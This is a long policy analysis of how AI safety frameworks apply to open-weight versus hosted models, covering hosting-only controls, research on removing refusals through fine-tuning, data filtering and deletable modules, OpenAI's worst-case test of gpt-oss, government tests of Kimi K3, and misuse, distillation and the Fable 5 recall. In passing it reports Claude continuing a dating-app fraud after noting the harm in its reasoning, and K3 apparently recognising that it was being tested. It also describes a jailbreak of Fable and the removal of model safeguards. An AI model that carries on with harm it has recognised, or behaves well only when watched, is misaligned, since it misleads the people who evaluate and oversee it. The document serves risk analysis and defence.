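OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the company's precautions into three stages. During research, staff contain models in sandboxes, or sealed-off computing environments. Once employees start using a model, the company tests its alignment and watches its behaviour closely. After outside release, the company protects against misuse and misalignment at scale. The first two stages happen before any outsider has the model, so a developer that plans to publish the weights can carry them out in full.

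Hosting matters at the third stage. Google lists six possible safeguards against misuse: safety training, monitoring, account moderation, finding and patching jailbreaks, user verification, and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). Only the safety training is included when someone downloads the weights. Outsiders can still report flaws in an open model, but the developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded.

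The table sorts twelve common controls. The last two columns describe what remains possible after the weights are public.

| Control | Where it works | What the developer can still do | What an outside host can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Before release | Run them in full beforehand and repeat them later, but not undo the release | Test the model before offering it |
| Weight security | Before release | Protect versions it has not published | Nothing useful, since the file is public |
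| Audits | Mainly before release | Open its tests, records and decisions to outsiders | Open its own service to auditors |
| Data filtering | Inside the weights | Rely on the gaps in the model's knowledge until someone fills them | Benefit from the same gaps |
| Refusal training | Inside the weights | Rely on the refusals until someone removes them | Keep, strengthen or remove the refusals |
| Input and output classifiers | On a server | Publish them, but not make people use them | Run them on every request |
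| Identity checks | On a server | Check customers of its own service | Check its own customers |
| Usage monitoring | On a server | Watch its own service | Watch its own service |
| Account bans | On a server | Ban people from its own service | Ban people, who may then go elsewhere |
| Updates | On a server | Publish a better version, but not replace old copies | Replace the version that its customers use |
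| Withdrawal | On a server | Stop distributing the file and close its own service | Stop serving the model |
| Incident reports | Partly on a server | Report what it learns from users, researchers and the press | Report what it sees on its own service |

Data filtering and refusal training both happen before release, but they are listed under the weights because they take effect there. In data filtering, the developer removes dangerous material, such as papers on enhancing viruses, before the model can learn from it. Refusal training may leave knowledge of that material in the model. How well either method survives tampering is a separate question.

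The six controls that work only on a server are hosting-dependent safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models to show the value of being able to update or withdraw a model. In April 2025, outside testers found that a new version of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

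Incident reporting depends only partly on hosting the model. OpenAI lists several ways it may learn of an incident, including automated monitoring, user complaints, its own employees, regulators and journalists. Most of these also work for an open-weight model. But without monitoring, the developer will usually hear of misuse only after someone else has noticed it, and a criminal running the model on a private machine has good reason to hide it.

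Developers can also temporarily get some of the advantages of hosting. Casper and colleagues recommend staged release, starting with a hosted service, so that the developer can adjust its safeguards or plans before publishing the weights. This gives the developer evidence about misuse, but only from people who know the company can see what they do and who can't yet retrain the model.

### What an outside host can do

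An outside host has the same technical powers over its customers as a closed-model developer, and can move them all to a safer version as soon as the model's developer publishes one. Casper and colleagues are right that open-weight models "generally cannot be centrally monitored", but each host can monitor its own customers. If most users reach a model through a handful of hosts, those hosts together may see most of its use.

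Outside hosts decide for themselves whether to look for misuse, because each of the frameworks above binds only the company that adopts it. A developer can write conditions into its licence, and Meta also publishes a guide for companies that deploy its models. Developers can also help hosts by publishing their safety tools. Meta uses one called LlamaFirewall to catch hidden instructions in the text that a model reads. Casper and colleagues think such tools can be very valuable alongside open weights, although anyone who runs a private copy can easily switch them off.

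Price competition gives hosts a reason to monitor less. Monitoring takes computing power, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. OpenAI introduced it as its Astra model approached the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed in September that the model had reached that threshold and needed stronger safeguards for release. An outside host might manage with cheaper monitoring. But when seven companies sell access to the same open-weight model, as they did with Muse Spark Open, a host that spends heavily on monitoring must charge more than its competitors or earn less. A closed-model developer faces less of this pressure because no other company can offer its model without its agreement.

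Hosts also know less than the developer about the model's dangerous abilities, because they see only the test results the developer has published. A host can ban a customer only from its own service, and the next host the customer tries will not know about the ban. Hosts could share information about dangerous users, as banks do about fraud, but that would require an agreement among them or a law.

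A data centre that only rents out machines has even less control. It knows who is paying and roughly how much computing power they use, but it doesn't normally read what customers type into a model they have installed themselves. It could cut off a customer after a complaint from the police, but it would have difficulty noticing the problem before then.

### One dangerous request by three routes

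Suppose someone with an undergraduate degree in biology wants an open-weight model to help them make a dangerous virus. The model's developer also sells access to it, as Moonshot does with Kimi. The developer has trained the model to refuse such requests and filtered some of the most dangerous papers out of its training data.

The person first tries the developer's own service, which in this example has every control in the table. Opening an account may require proof of identity. Under METR's template, a company could send questions about advanced biology from unverified customers to a weaker model. A classifier then scans the question for signs of weapons work. If the question gets through, the model may refuse it, or may answer but get important steps wrong because the papers were not in its training data. A second classifier scans the answer before the person sees it. Monitoring software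 can connect the question with others the person asked last week, and an employee can then review the conversations, close the account and call the police. If the person finds a way past the filters, the developer can block that method for all users.

Identity checks also allow developers to give trusted users more access. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifiers, so a vaccine researcher with a good reason to ask about viruses may get an answer that a stranger would not. A developer can grant such exemptions only if it knows who is asking.

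The person next tries an outside host. The weights are the same, so the model has the same refusals and the same gaps in its knowledge. The other safeguards depend on the host. If it runs good classifiers and reviews its logs, the person meets much the same obstacles as before. If it does neither, the model's training is the only safeguard. In either case, the developer learns of the conversation only if the host reports it.

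Finally, the person downloads the weights. This takes some skill and, for the largest models, expensive hardware, which already stops some people. After that there is no account to close, no classifier unless the person installs one, and no log that anyone else will read. The model may still refuse at first, but the person can try thousands of jailbreaks without risking a ban, fine-tune the model to comply, or look for a version that someone else has altered. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

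Once someone has removed the model's refusals, the only control left inside it is the filtering of its training data. That person would have to find the missing knowledge elsewhere and either train it into the model or include it with each question. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can still screen their orders and the police can still investigate, but neither depends on the developer's safety framework.

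Tests before release matter most when someone runs a private copy of the model. On a hosted service, a developer that underestimates a model's abilities can notice the mistake and add a filter the same day. It can't do that to a private copy, so its last chance to act was the decision to publish. If its testers retrained the model as an attacker would and found that it still gave a novice little help, the person in this example gains little from the download. If they tested only the version trained to refuse harmful requests, nobody knows how much the download would help that person.

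### What is true by definition

If closed-model developers published a model, they could not ban users of a private copy, or monitor, update or withdraw that copy. They need no experiment to show this, because these controls work only through the machine that runs the model, and a private copy runs on someone else's machine.

This is certain only for copies outside the developer's control. While a company still holds the only copy of a model, it can certainly test it, filter its training data, give auditors access and decide not to publish it. The claim that no part of a safety framework can be enforced on an open-weight model is therefore false by definition, whatever the evidence about particular safeguards.

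The claim about guardrails is different because it concerns the weights themselves. Google may be right that "any safeguards" can be removed, but this doesn't follow from the definition of "open-weight". A model that never learned how to make a weapon might still lack that knowledge after considerable tampering. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so they set developers the more modest aim of making harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. Only experiments can show whether undoing a model's safeguards takes an afternoon on a rented computer or months of work by specialists.

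We also need evidence on how much protection a developer gives up by publishing the weights. If a determined person can use prompts to get past a hosted model's filters, the developer's service in the example above is less safe than it appears from its long list of controls. If most would-be attackers lack the skill or hardware to run a large model themselves, careful hosts could stop many of them even after the weights are public.

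## Whether safeguards survive the release of weights

Refusal training, the most common safeguard inside a model's weights, rarely survives an attempt to remove it. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data holds up much better, at least in small models, but it fails when someone gives the model the missing information. A developer can still measure how dangerous a model would become if an attacker altered it, as OpenAI did before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025.

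### How quickly refusals disappear

Hugging Face hosts thousands of models labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning someone has deliberately removed their refusals. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss have had their refusals removed, and that bypassing a model's safeguards takes little expertise or money. The labels don't show what people do with these models, and some users may just be tired of a chatbot that refuses harmless questions. But Casper and colleagues cite serious harm from altered open models more generally. For example, modified image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

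Researchers often measure a safeguard's strength by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples and counting the training steps until the safeguard fails. Each step adjusts the weights once, based on a small batch of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, such fine-tuning has consistently undone the best safety training within dozens of steps.

More careful safety training doesn't seem to solve the problem. OpenAI used its latest methods to teach gpt-oss to refuse unsafe requests. When its own researchers set out to reverse this training, the refusal rate fell to nearly zero and the model kept its general abilities (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). This is probably because refusal training changes what a model does with its knowledge but doesn't remove the knowledge.

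Refusals can also disappear by accident. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it for an ordinary purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records could weaken the model's safety training without knowing it. Amodei called guardrails on open-weight models "very difficult", which if anything understates the problem for refusals.

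### Training meant to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make safeguards sturdier by training the finished model further. Some methods, known as unlearning, aim to erase particular knowledge. Others simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights so that later harmful fine-tuning makes less progress.

The inventors of these defences often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues write that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last for only several hundred steps. The units differ, since one step can use several examples, but Casper and colleagues treat the gap as real. They add that a defence can withstand one attack and fail against another, and that small changes in an attack's settings can decide whether it succeeds. Regulators should therefore put little weight on tamper-resistance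 figures that come only from a method's inventors.

Methods that survive repeated fine-tuning tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) decided against using one well-known method, TAR, because it was expensive and delicate. Other researchers had already found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model's writing less fluent.

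Another method, called circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful text scrambles its internal processing. In tests, it did little damage to the model's other abilities and worked well as long as nobody changed the weights. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, with no harmful content, quickly undid it.

Newer research aims to stop a model from acquiring a dangerous ability it doesn't yet have. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) treats this as a contest between an attacker, who fine-tunes the published model to do well in a forbidden subject, and a defender, who must act before release and tries to prevent this without harming the model's performance in other subjects. Given how earlier defences fared, outsiders need to try to break this one before anyone relies on it.

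### Filtering the training data

An attacker can't extract dangerous knowledge that a model never learned. To test this idea, O'Brien and colleagues, most of them from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data with dangerous biology removed.

The researchers first searched every document for terms such as "pathogen". More than 90 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. The researchers could then use a small AI classifier to select which of the rest to remove. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and deleted every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training data. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model.

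Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is relevant to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Anyone could score 46 per cent on the original test just by choosing the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder format in which the model couldn't compare the choices, and the filtered models did about as well on it as random guessing. The filtered models showed no measurable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

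The researchers then attacked their own models with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about dangerous biology. The filtered models still resisted substantially, more than ten times as much as earlier methods had achieved. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which had undone circuit breaking, did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

The ten-thousand-step attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics chips. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, warn that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting the right text might be a bigger obstacle, but they say it's unclear how much this would slow an attacker. A larger model would also cost more to retrain, although one capable group could do the work and share the result with everyone else.

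A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model can still use the missing information when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models each question with the paper's abstract. The filtered models did well because they could find the answers in the abstracts. Connecting a filtered model to a search engine could have the same effect. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such text, but none of the defences the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstracts.

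O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model, so the model adds little. This is less convincing if the person wouldn't understand the paper or know which one to look for. Human experts search their own field better than novices do. The same may be true of models, so a filtered model may also be worse at finding the information it lacks. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

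Filtering training data seems to work for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rude language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Cybersecurity is harder to filter than biology because the knowledge needed to attack a computer system overlaps so much with the knowledge needed to defend it.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous biology out of the model's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini. They concluded that filtering had brought no "easy wins".

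The two results may differ because O'Brien and colleagues deleted every document they flagged, while a dataset cut in half can still contain most of the important facts. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filter matter, but say that developers rarely publish enough information to compare filters. Stella Biderman, who came up with the idea for the *Deep Ignorance* study, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the large AI companies could afford this kind of research but were "incredibly secretive" about their training data. A law that required developers to filter their data would therefore achieve little unless someone also tested the finished model.

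### Modules that a developer can delete

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), the research Amodei cited in his July post, takes a different approach. In this collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic, the researchers let a model learn dangerous subjects but tried to confine that knowledge to parts the developer can remove. They call the method GRAM.

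GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer of the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the algorithm always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the rest of the model. Knowledge of virology therefore builds up mostly in that module, which the developer can later delete. With four modules, one training run can produce sixteen versions. A developer could sell the full version to vetted laboratories as a hosted service and publish a version without the dangerous modules.

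The researchers scored each model by how much training an ordinary model needed to predict the same text equally well. A score of 1 matches the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.5 matches that model halfway through its training. In an experiment on children's stories, deleting a topic's module reduced the score on that topic to 0.77, while models that had never seen the topic scored 0.78. These scores are this high because much of the skill of predicting a story is knowing ordinary English. After further training on the deleted topic, the two scores rose to 0.86 and 0.87. A model treated with an ordinary unlearning method went from 0.84 to 0.98, recovering almost completely.

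A second experiment used real papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and code in a rare programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, and the model's general performance stayed close to normal. When the researchers removed the subject labels from half the training data, GRAM did better than filtering, scoring 0.60 on the deleted subjects against 0.85 for filtering (lower is better). This could matter in practice, since nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly. GRAM's general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99.

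The attack in these experiments was weak. For each real subject, Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens to try to restore the deleted knowledge, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models. Roland's team calls this a test against "a limited adversary" and expects that a stronger attack would partly restore the knowledge, as it would in a filtered model.

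The models were also tiny by current standards: the largest had 5 billion parameters, less than one five-hundredth as many as Kimi K3. The gap between the full and reduced versions grew with size, which is encouraging, but Roland and colleagues add in an online summary that the larger models were still better at the deleted subjects in absolute terms. They measured only how well the models predicted text, so nobody knows how a reduced model would do with a virology paper in its prompt. Deleting a module is meant to imitate filtering, so it probably has the same weakness.

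Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary. The company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. It also warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them. Amodei was therefore right to call the research promising, but it offers little to a developer who wants to publish a powerful model today.

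*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) presents REX, a similar method that other researchers have since designed specifically for open release. REX moves hazardous knowledge into newly added parts of a model and deletes those parts before publication. A light round of unlearning then removes some of the hazardous knowledge that remains. The method is meant to keep the published model safe when people fine-tune it for ordinary purposes, which is easier than resisting someone who wants the dangerous knowledge back.

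Researchers attacked these safeguards with very different amounts of training, so the results in the table do not form a ranking.

| Safeguard | Attack and result | Cost in useful ability | If someone supplies the missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant training | The best methods last several hundred steps when outsiders attack them | Often a loss of knowledge and fluency in the sturdier methods | Circuit breaking helps, but not after fine-tuning |
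| Data filtering | Substantial resistance through 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens | None measured in models with 6.9 billion parameters | Fails |
| Deleted modules (GRAM) | About as resistant as filtering after half a million tokens per subject | Small in models with up to 5 billion parameters | Unknown |

### Problems that researchers have not solved

A survey by Casper and colleagues, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026, lists sixteen open technical problems. The most serious for enforcing safety frameworks is that nobody knows whether a model can resist tampering well enough to meaningfully hinder misuse.

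Testing is also inadequate. Most studies of tamper resistance test only fine-tuning, but merging, pruning and quantisation can weaken safeguards too. Researchers have not agreed on which attacks a developer should try, or how to compare an attack measured in steps with one measured in money. Casper and colleagues worry that without common tests, developers could get good results with superficial safeguards.

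Data filtering has its own problems. A filter has to work across many languages, and developers may not discover a mistake until the end of a long and expensive training run. A model might also work out dangerous knowledge from harmless documents that a filter would have no reason to remove. Researchers don't yet understand this well enough to predict when it could happen.

Some proposals avoid these problems by not releasing the whole model. A developer could publish most of the weights and keep the rest on its own server, so that nobody could run the model without the developer's help. But attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small, and constantly exchanging data with the server slows the model down. Encryption could in theory let people hold a model that they can't use without permission, but current methods only work on models of tens of millions of parameters. Either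 method would also keep the developer in control, so the model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer that can't rely on safeguards surviving release can assume they will fail and measure the capabilities an attacker would then have. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. Its safety framework at the time set a "High" threshold for each kind of danger. In biology, a model reached that threshold if it could give a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat.

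According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, and whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing power, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's best training methods. After removing the model's refusals, they trained one version to answer difficult biology questions using a web browser and another on 264 hacking challenges.

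The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It still did worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3 on all but one of the company's main biology tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High threshold. It also fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking version barely improved. Neither it nor o3 could complete any of five simulated attacks on computer networks without hints. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded from the results that even the altered model did not reach High.

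OpenAI had applied its safety framework to an open-weight model. It had a threshold, tested the model after modifying it as an attacker might, and asked an internal group to judge the result before publishing the weights. It didn't count on refusals, monitoring or account bans to reduce the risk. Its conclusion therefore holds even if no safeguard survives release, provided that OpenAI's testers were at least as good as the attackers.

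gpt-oss passed because it wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, as High capability in biology and released it with safeguards. The company could not have relied on the same safeguards for an open model of equal ability. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High, and wrote that safe releases would then probably require new methods.

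### Who sets the baseline

The comparison with other open models is the weakest part of the test. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with a version of DeepSeek's R1. SecureBio, an outside organisation that studies biological risks, found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better than R1. Alibaba and Moonshot then released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art, so its competitors' releases made its own easier to justify.

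Özcan and colleagues object that this baseline is "a moving target". If every developer compares its model with the latest one from a competitor, open models could become very dangerous through a series of releases that each look harmless. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and say developers should consider total risk as well as the marginal risk of each release. OpenAI's High threshold addresses total risk, because it doesn't rise when a competitor publishes a better model. The objection therefore applies to only half of the test, though OpenAI wrote the threshold and could change it.

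The comparison was also uneven because OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible but did not do the same to the competing models. It therefore underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so the comparison erred on the side of caution.

Özcan and colleagues also complain that OpenAI made the decision without external oversight. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang did review the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent, and added a new test of laboratory knowledge as a result. But the company chose the reviewers, decided which advice to follow and had the final say on release. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the West Point military academy, makes the same criticism of the whole industry, arguing that developers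 compete publicly on capability but measure safety in private against standards they set themselves.

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable tests. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it before release by fine-tuning it for harm. Google had described such tests on its smaller Gemma models in 2024, and Meta's current framework requires them for open releases.

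### Tests of Kimi K3 and other recent models

Governments have begun to test open-weight models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities in July 2026 and published their results on 23 July, four days before the planned release of the weights.

One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking a month earlier. But CAISI (2026) reported that K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target machine. The strongest models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

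The institutes also asked K3 to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. The network had no one defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result shows that K3 can attack small, poorly protected systems once it has a way in, but not that it could break into a well-defended company.

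K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so the institutes did not need to remove its refusals. For hacking at least, it therefore hardly matters whether K3's safeguards would survive release. The institutes did have to switch off the safeguards around the American models to measure what those models could do.

The assessment was much narrower than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. It covered only cybersecurity, and the institutes reported no attempt to make K3 more dangerous through fine-tuning. That omission may matter less for hacking than for biology, since Wallace and colleagues gained so little from training gpt-oss on hacking challenges. Results for biology could be quite different, but the institutes published none.

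An earlier American test also concentrated on ability. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American ones. A former State Department official writing in Just Security recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The K3 assessment, however, showed that governments can publish in days. Neither institute had the power to make Moonshot wait for the results or act on them.

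Private researchers can test a model more thoroughly once they have the weights. Anzen Research audited K3's behaviour after the release and published all its logs so that others could check the work. In nearly every case, Anzen found signs that K3 had identified the situation as a test, so good behaviour in the audit may be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. K3's scores for misaligned behaviour and for persuasion also differed several-fold between two ways of setting up the model.

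Anzen also found that some of the refusals it recorded were partly due to the company hosting K3, not just the model. Testing an open-weight model through a hosted service can therefore make the model look safer than it is. Testers who want to know how the model would behave for an attacker who has the weights need to run it on their own machines.

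## Whether safeguards hold on hosted models

Hosting a model makes it possible to enforce a safety framework, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will. In 2025 and 2026, closed-model developers banned thousands of abusive accounts, and one took its best models offline within hours of a government order. Yet some misuse continued for weeks before anyone stopped it, and OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. Most of the evidence comes from the developers, who can count only the misuse they notice.

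### Finding and banning abusers

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only banned accounts for which the company knew enough about what the users had done. Of these users, 560 had worked on malware with Claude, while only 54 had used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. Anthropic could therefore see many of them while they were still preparing an attack.

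The banned users also seemed to become more dangerous. Anthropic scores them on a 100-point scale, and the share it rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Claude also graded one component of the score. Nobody knows how many attackers the company missed, so these figures don't measure what share of misuse it catches.

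Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives a better idea of how long misuse can last. It covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransoms, stole a victim's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another, a lone French-speaking activist ran a hacking campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The activist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties and media companies, and broke into at least 14.

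Three weeks is much longer than a break-in can take. The ShinyHunters affiliates once went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Banning them afterwards may prevent the next attack, but it doesn't recover the data. Identity checks also fail when attackers use stolen keys, because the account belongs to an honest customer and the attacker's requests are mixed in with that customer's.

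Some misuse looks harmless in any single conversation. One operator used Claude to run fake profiles on a network of dating apps, sending about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Each exchange resembled ordinary role-play, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all those that Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued. A company that can compare thousands of conversations and accounts has a much better chance of noticing this kind of fraud than a filter that checks one conversation at a time.

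Even a company with complete logs may need outside help to detect misuse. Anthropic began investigating a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. In another case, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles. Anthropic says it stopped the operation early, before the sites found a real audience. But the agency had registered the sites in mid-2025, and Anthropic removed its account in December at the earliest, so the sites had probably been running for months.

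### Distillation through fake accounts

Bans work worst against organisations that can easily replace their accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but Chinese developers can buy it from resellers who open accounts under false names. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), by February DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. One network of resellers ran over 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

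Anthropic had strengthened its defences by September, but the numbers it published that month were much larger than its earlier ones. The numbers cover different periods, so the table gives only a rough idea of the growth.

| Company | Exchanges in Anthropic's February account | Exchanges in Anthropic's September account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | No figure | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
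| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | No figure | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Xiaomi | No figure | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

At its peak, Alibaba's operation collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day. When Anthropic banned one group of almost 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Another developer sent more than 12,000 test requests to find out which would make Claude reveal its internal reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

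Anthropic is accusing its competitors here, and it wants Washington to act against them. Axios notes that critics call distillation a standard part of AI development and think Anthropic is poorly placed to complain, since it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books. That is a fair reason to have less sympathy for Anthropic. But the company is also admitting that its own access rules failed on a very large scale, which reflects badly on a business that sells controlled access.

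It's less clear how much ability the competitors gained, because the figures count exchanges, not what a model learned from them. Anthropic says its own research shows that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, but it gives no measurements. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the new model, and several of the companies in the table publish their weights. Some of a hosted model's abilities may therefore end up in published weights that nobody can recall, even if the hosted model's own weights never leave the developer's servers.

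Stronger filters help protect a model's skills from being copied, but a careful developer can't solve the problem alone. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they considered the safeguards on both weaker. Fable's filters could not stop Zhipu from learning much the same skills from those models.

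### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable had strong protections against misuse for hacking and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer protections and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

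Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials about the finding, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an export control order from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer's access to both models that day. Its other models stayed online.

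The order stopped all authorised use within hours, including by customers who had done nothing wrong. If Anthropic had known its users' nationality, it could have kept serving Americans. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

About 100 security specialists, including Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, were among the first to complain, in an open letter published on 15 June. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) quotes their complaint that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) reported that European and Canadian leaders worried that Washington could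 cut off projects in their countries without warning.

*Total Recall*, by Forrester, a research firm that advises businesses, recommended exploring locally run models and providers outside the United States as a backup. A customer following this advice might well choose an open-weight model. Recalling a hosted model for safety reasons can therefore push people towards models that nobody can recall.

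The recall may also have prevented very little harm. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The company had an interest in playing down the problem. But the government's letter had given no details of its concern, and Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI later agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong.

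While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead. Because Anthropic hosts the models, it could install the classifier for every user at once, about two and a half weeks after the order. But the new classifier also flags harmless requests from programmers writing or fixing code more often.

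Access to the models returned in stages. The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic dates that approval to 26 June. The government lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and public access resumed on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos for its foreign partners.

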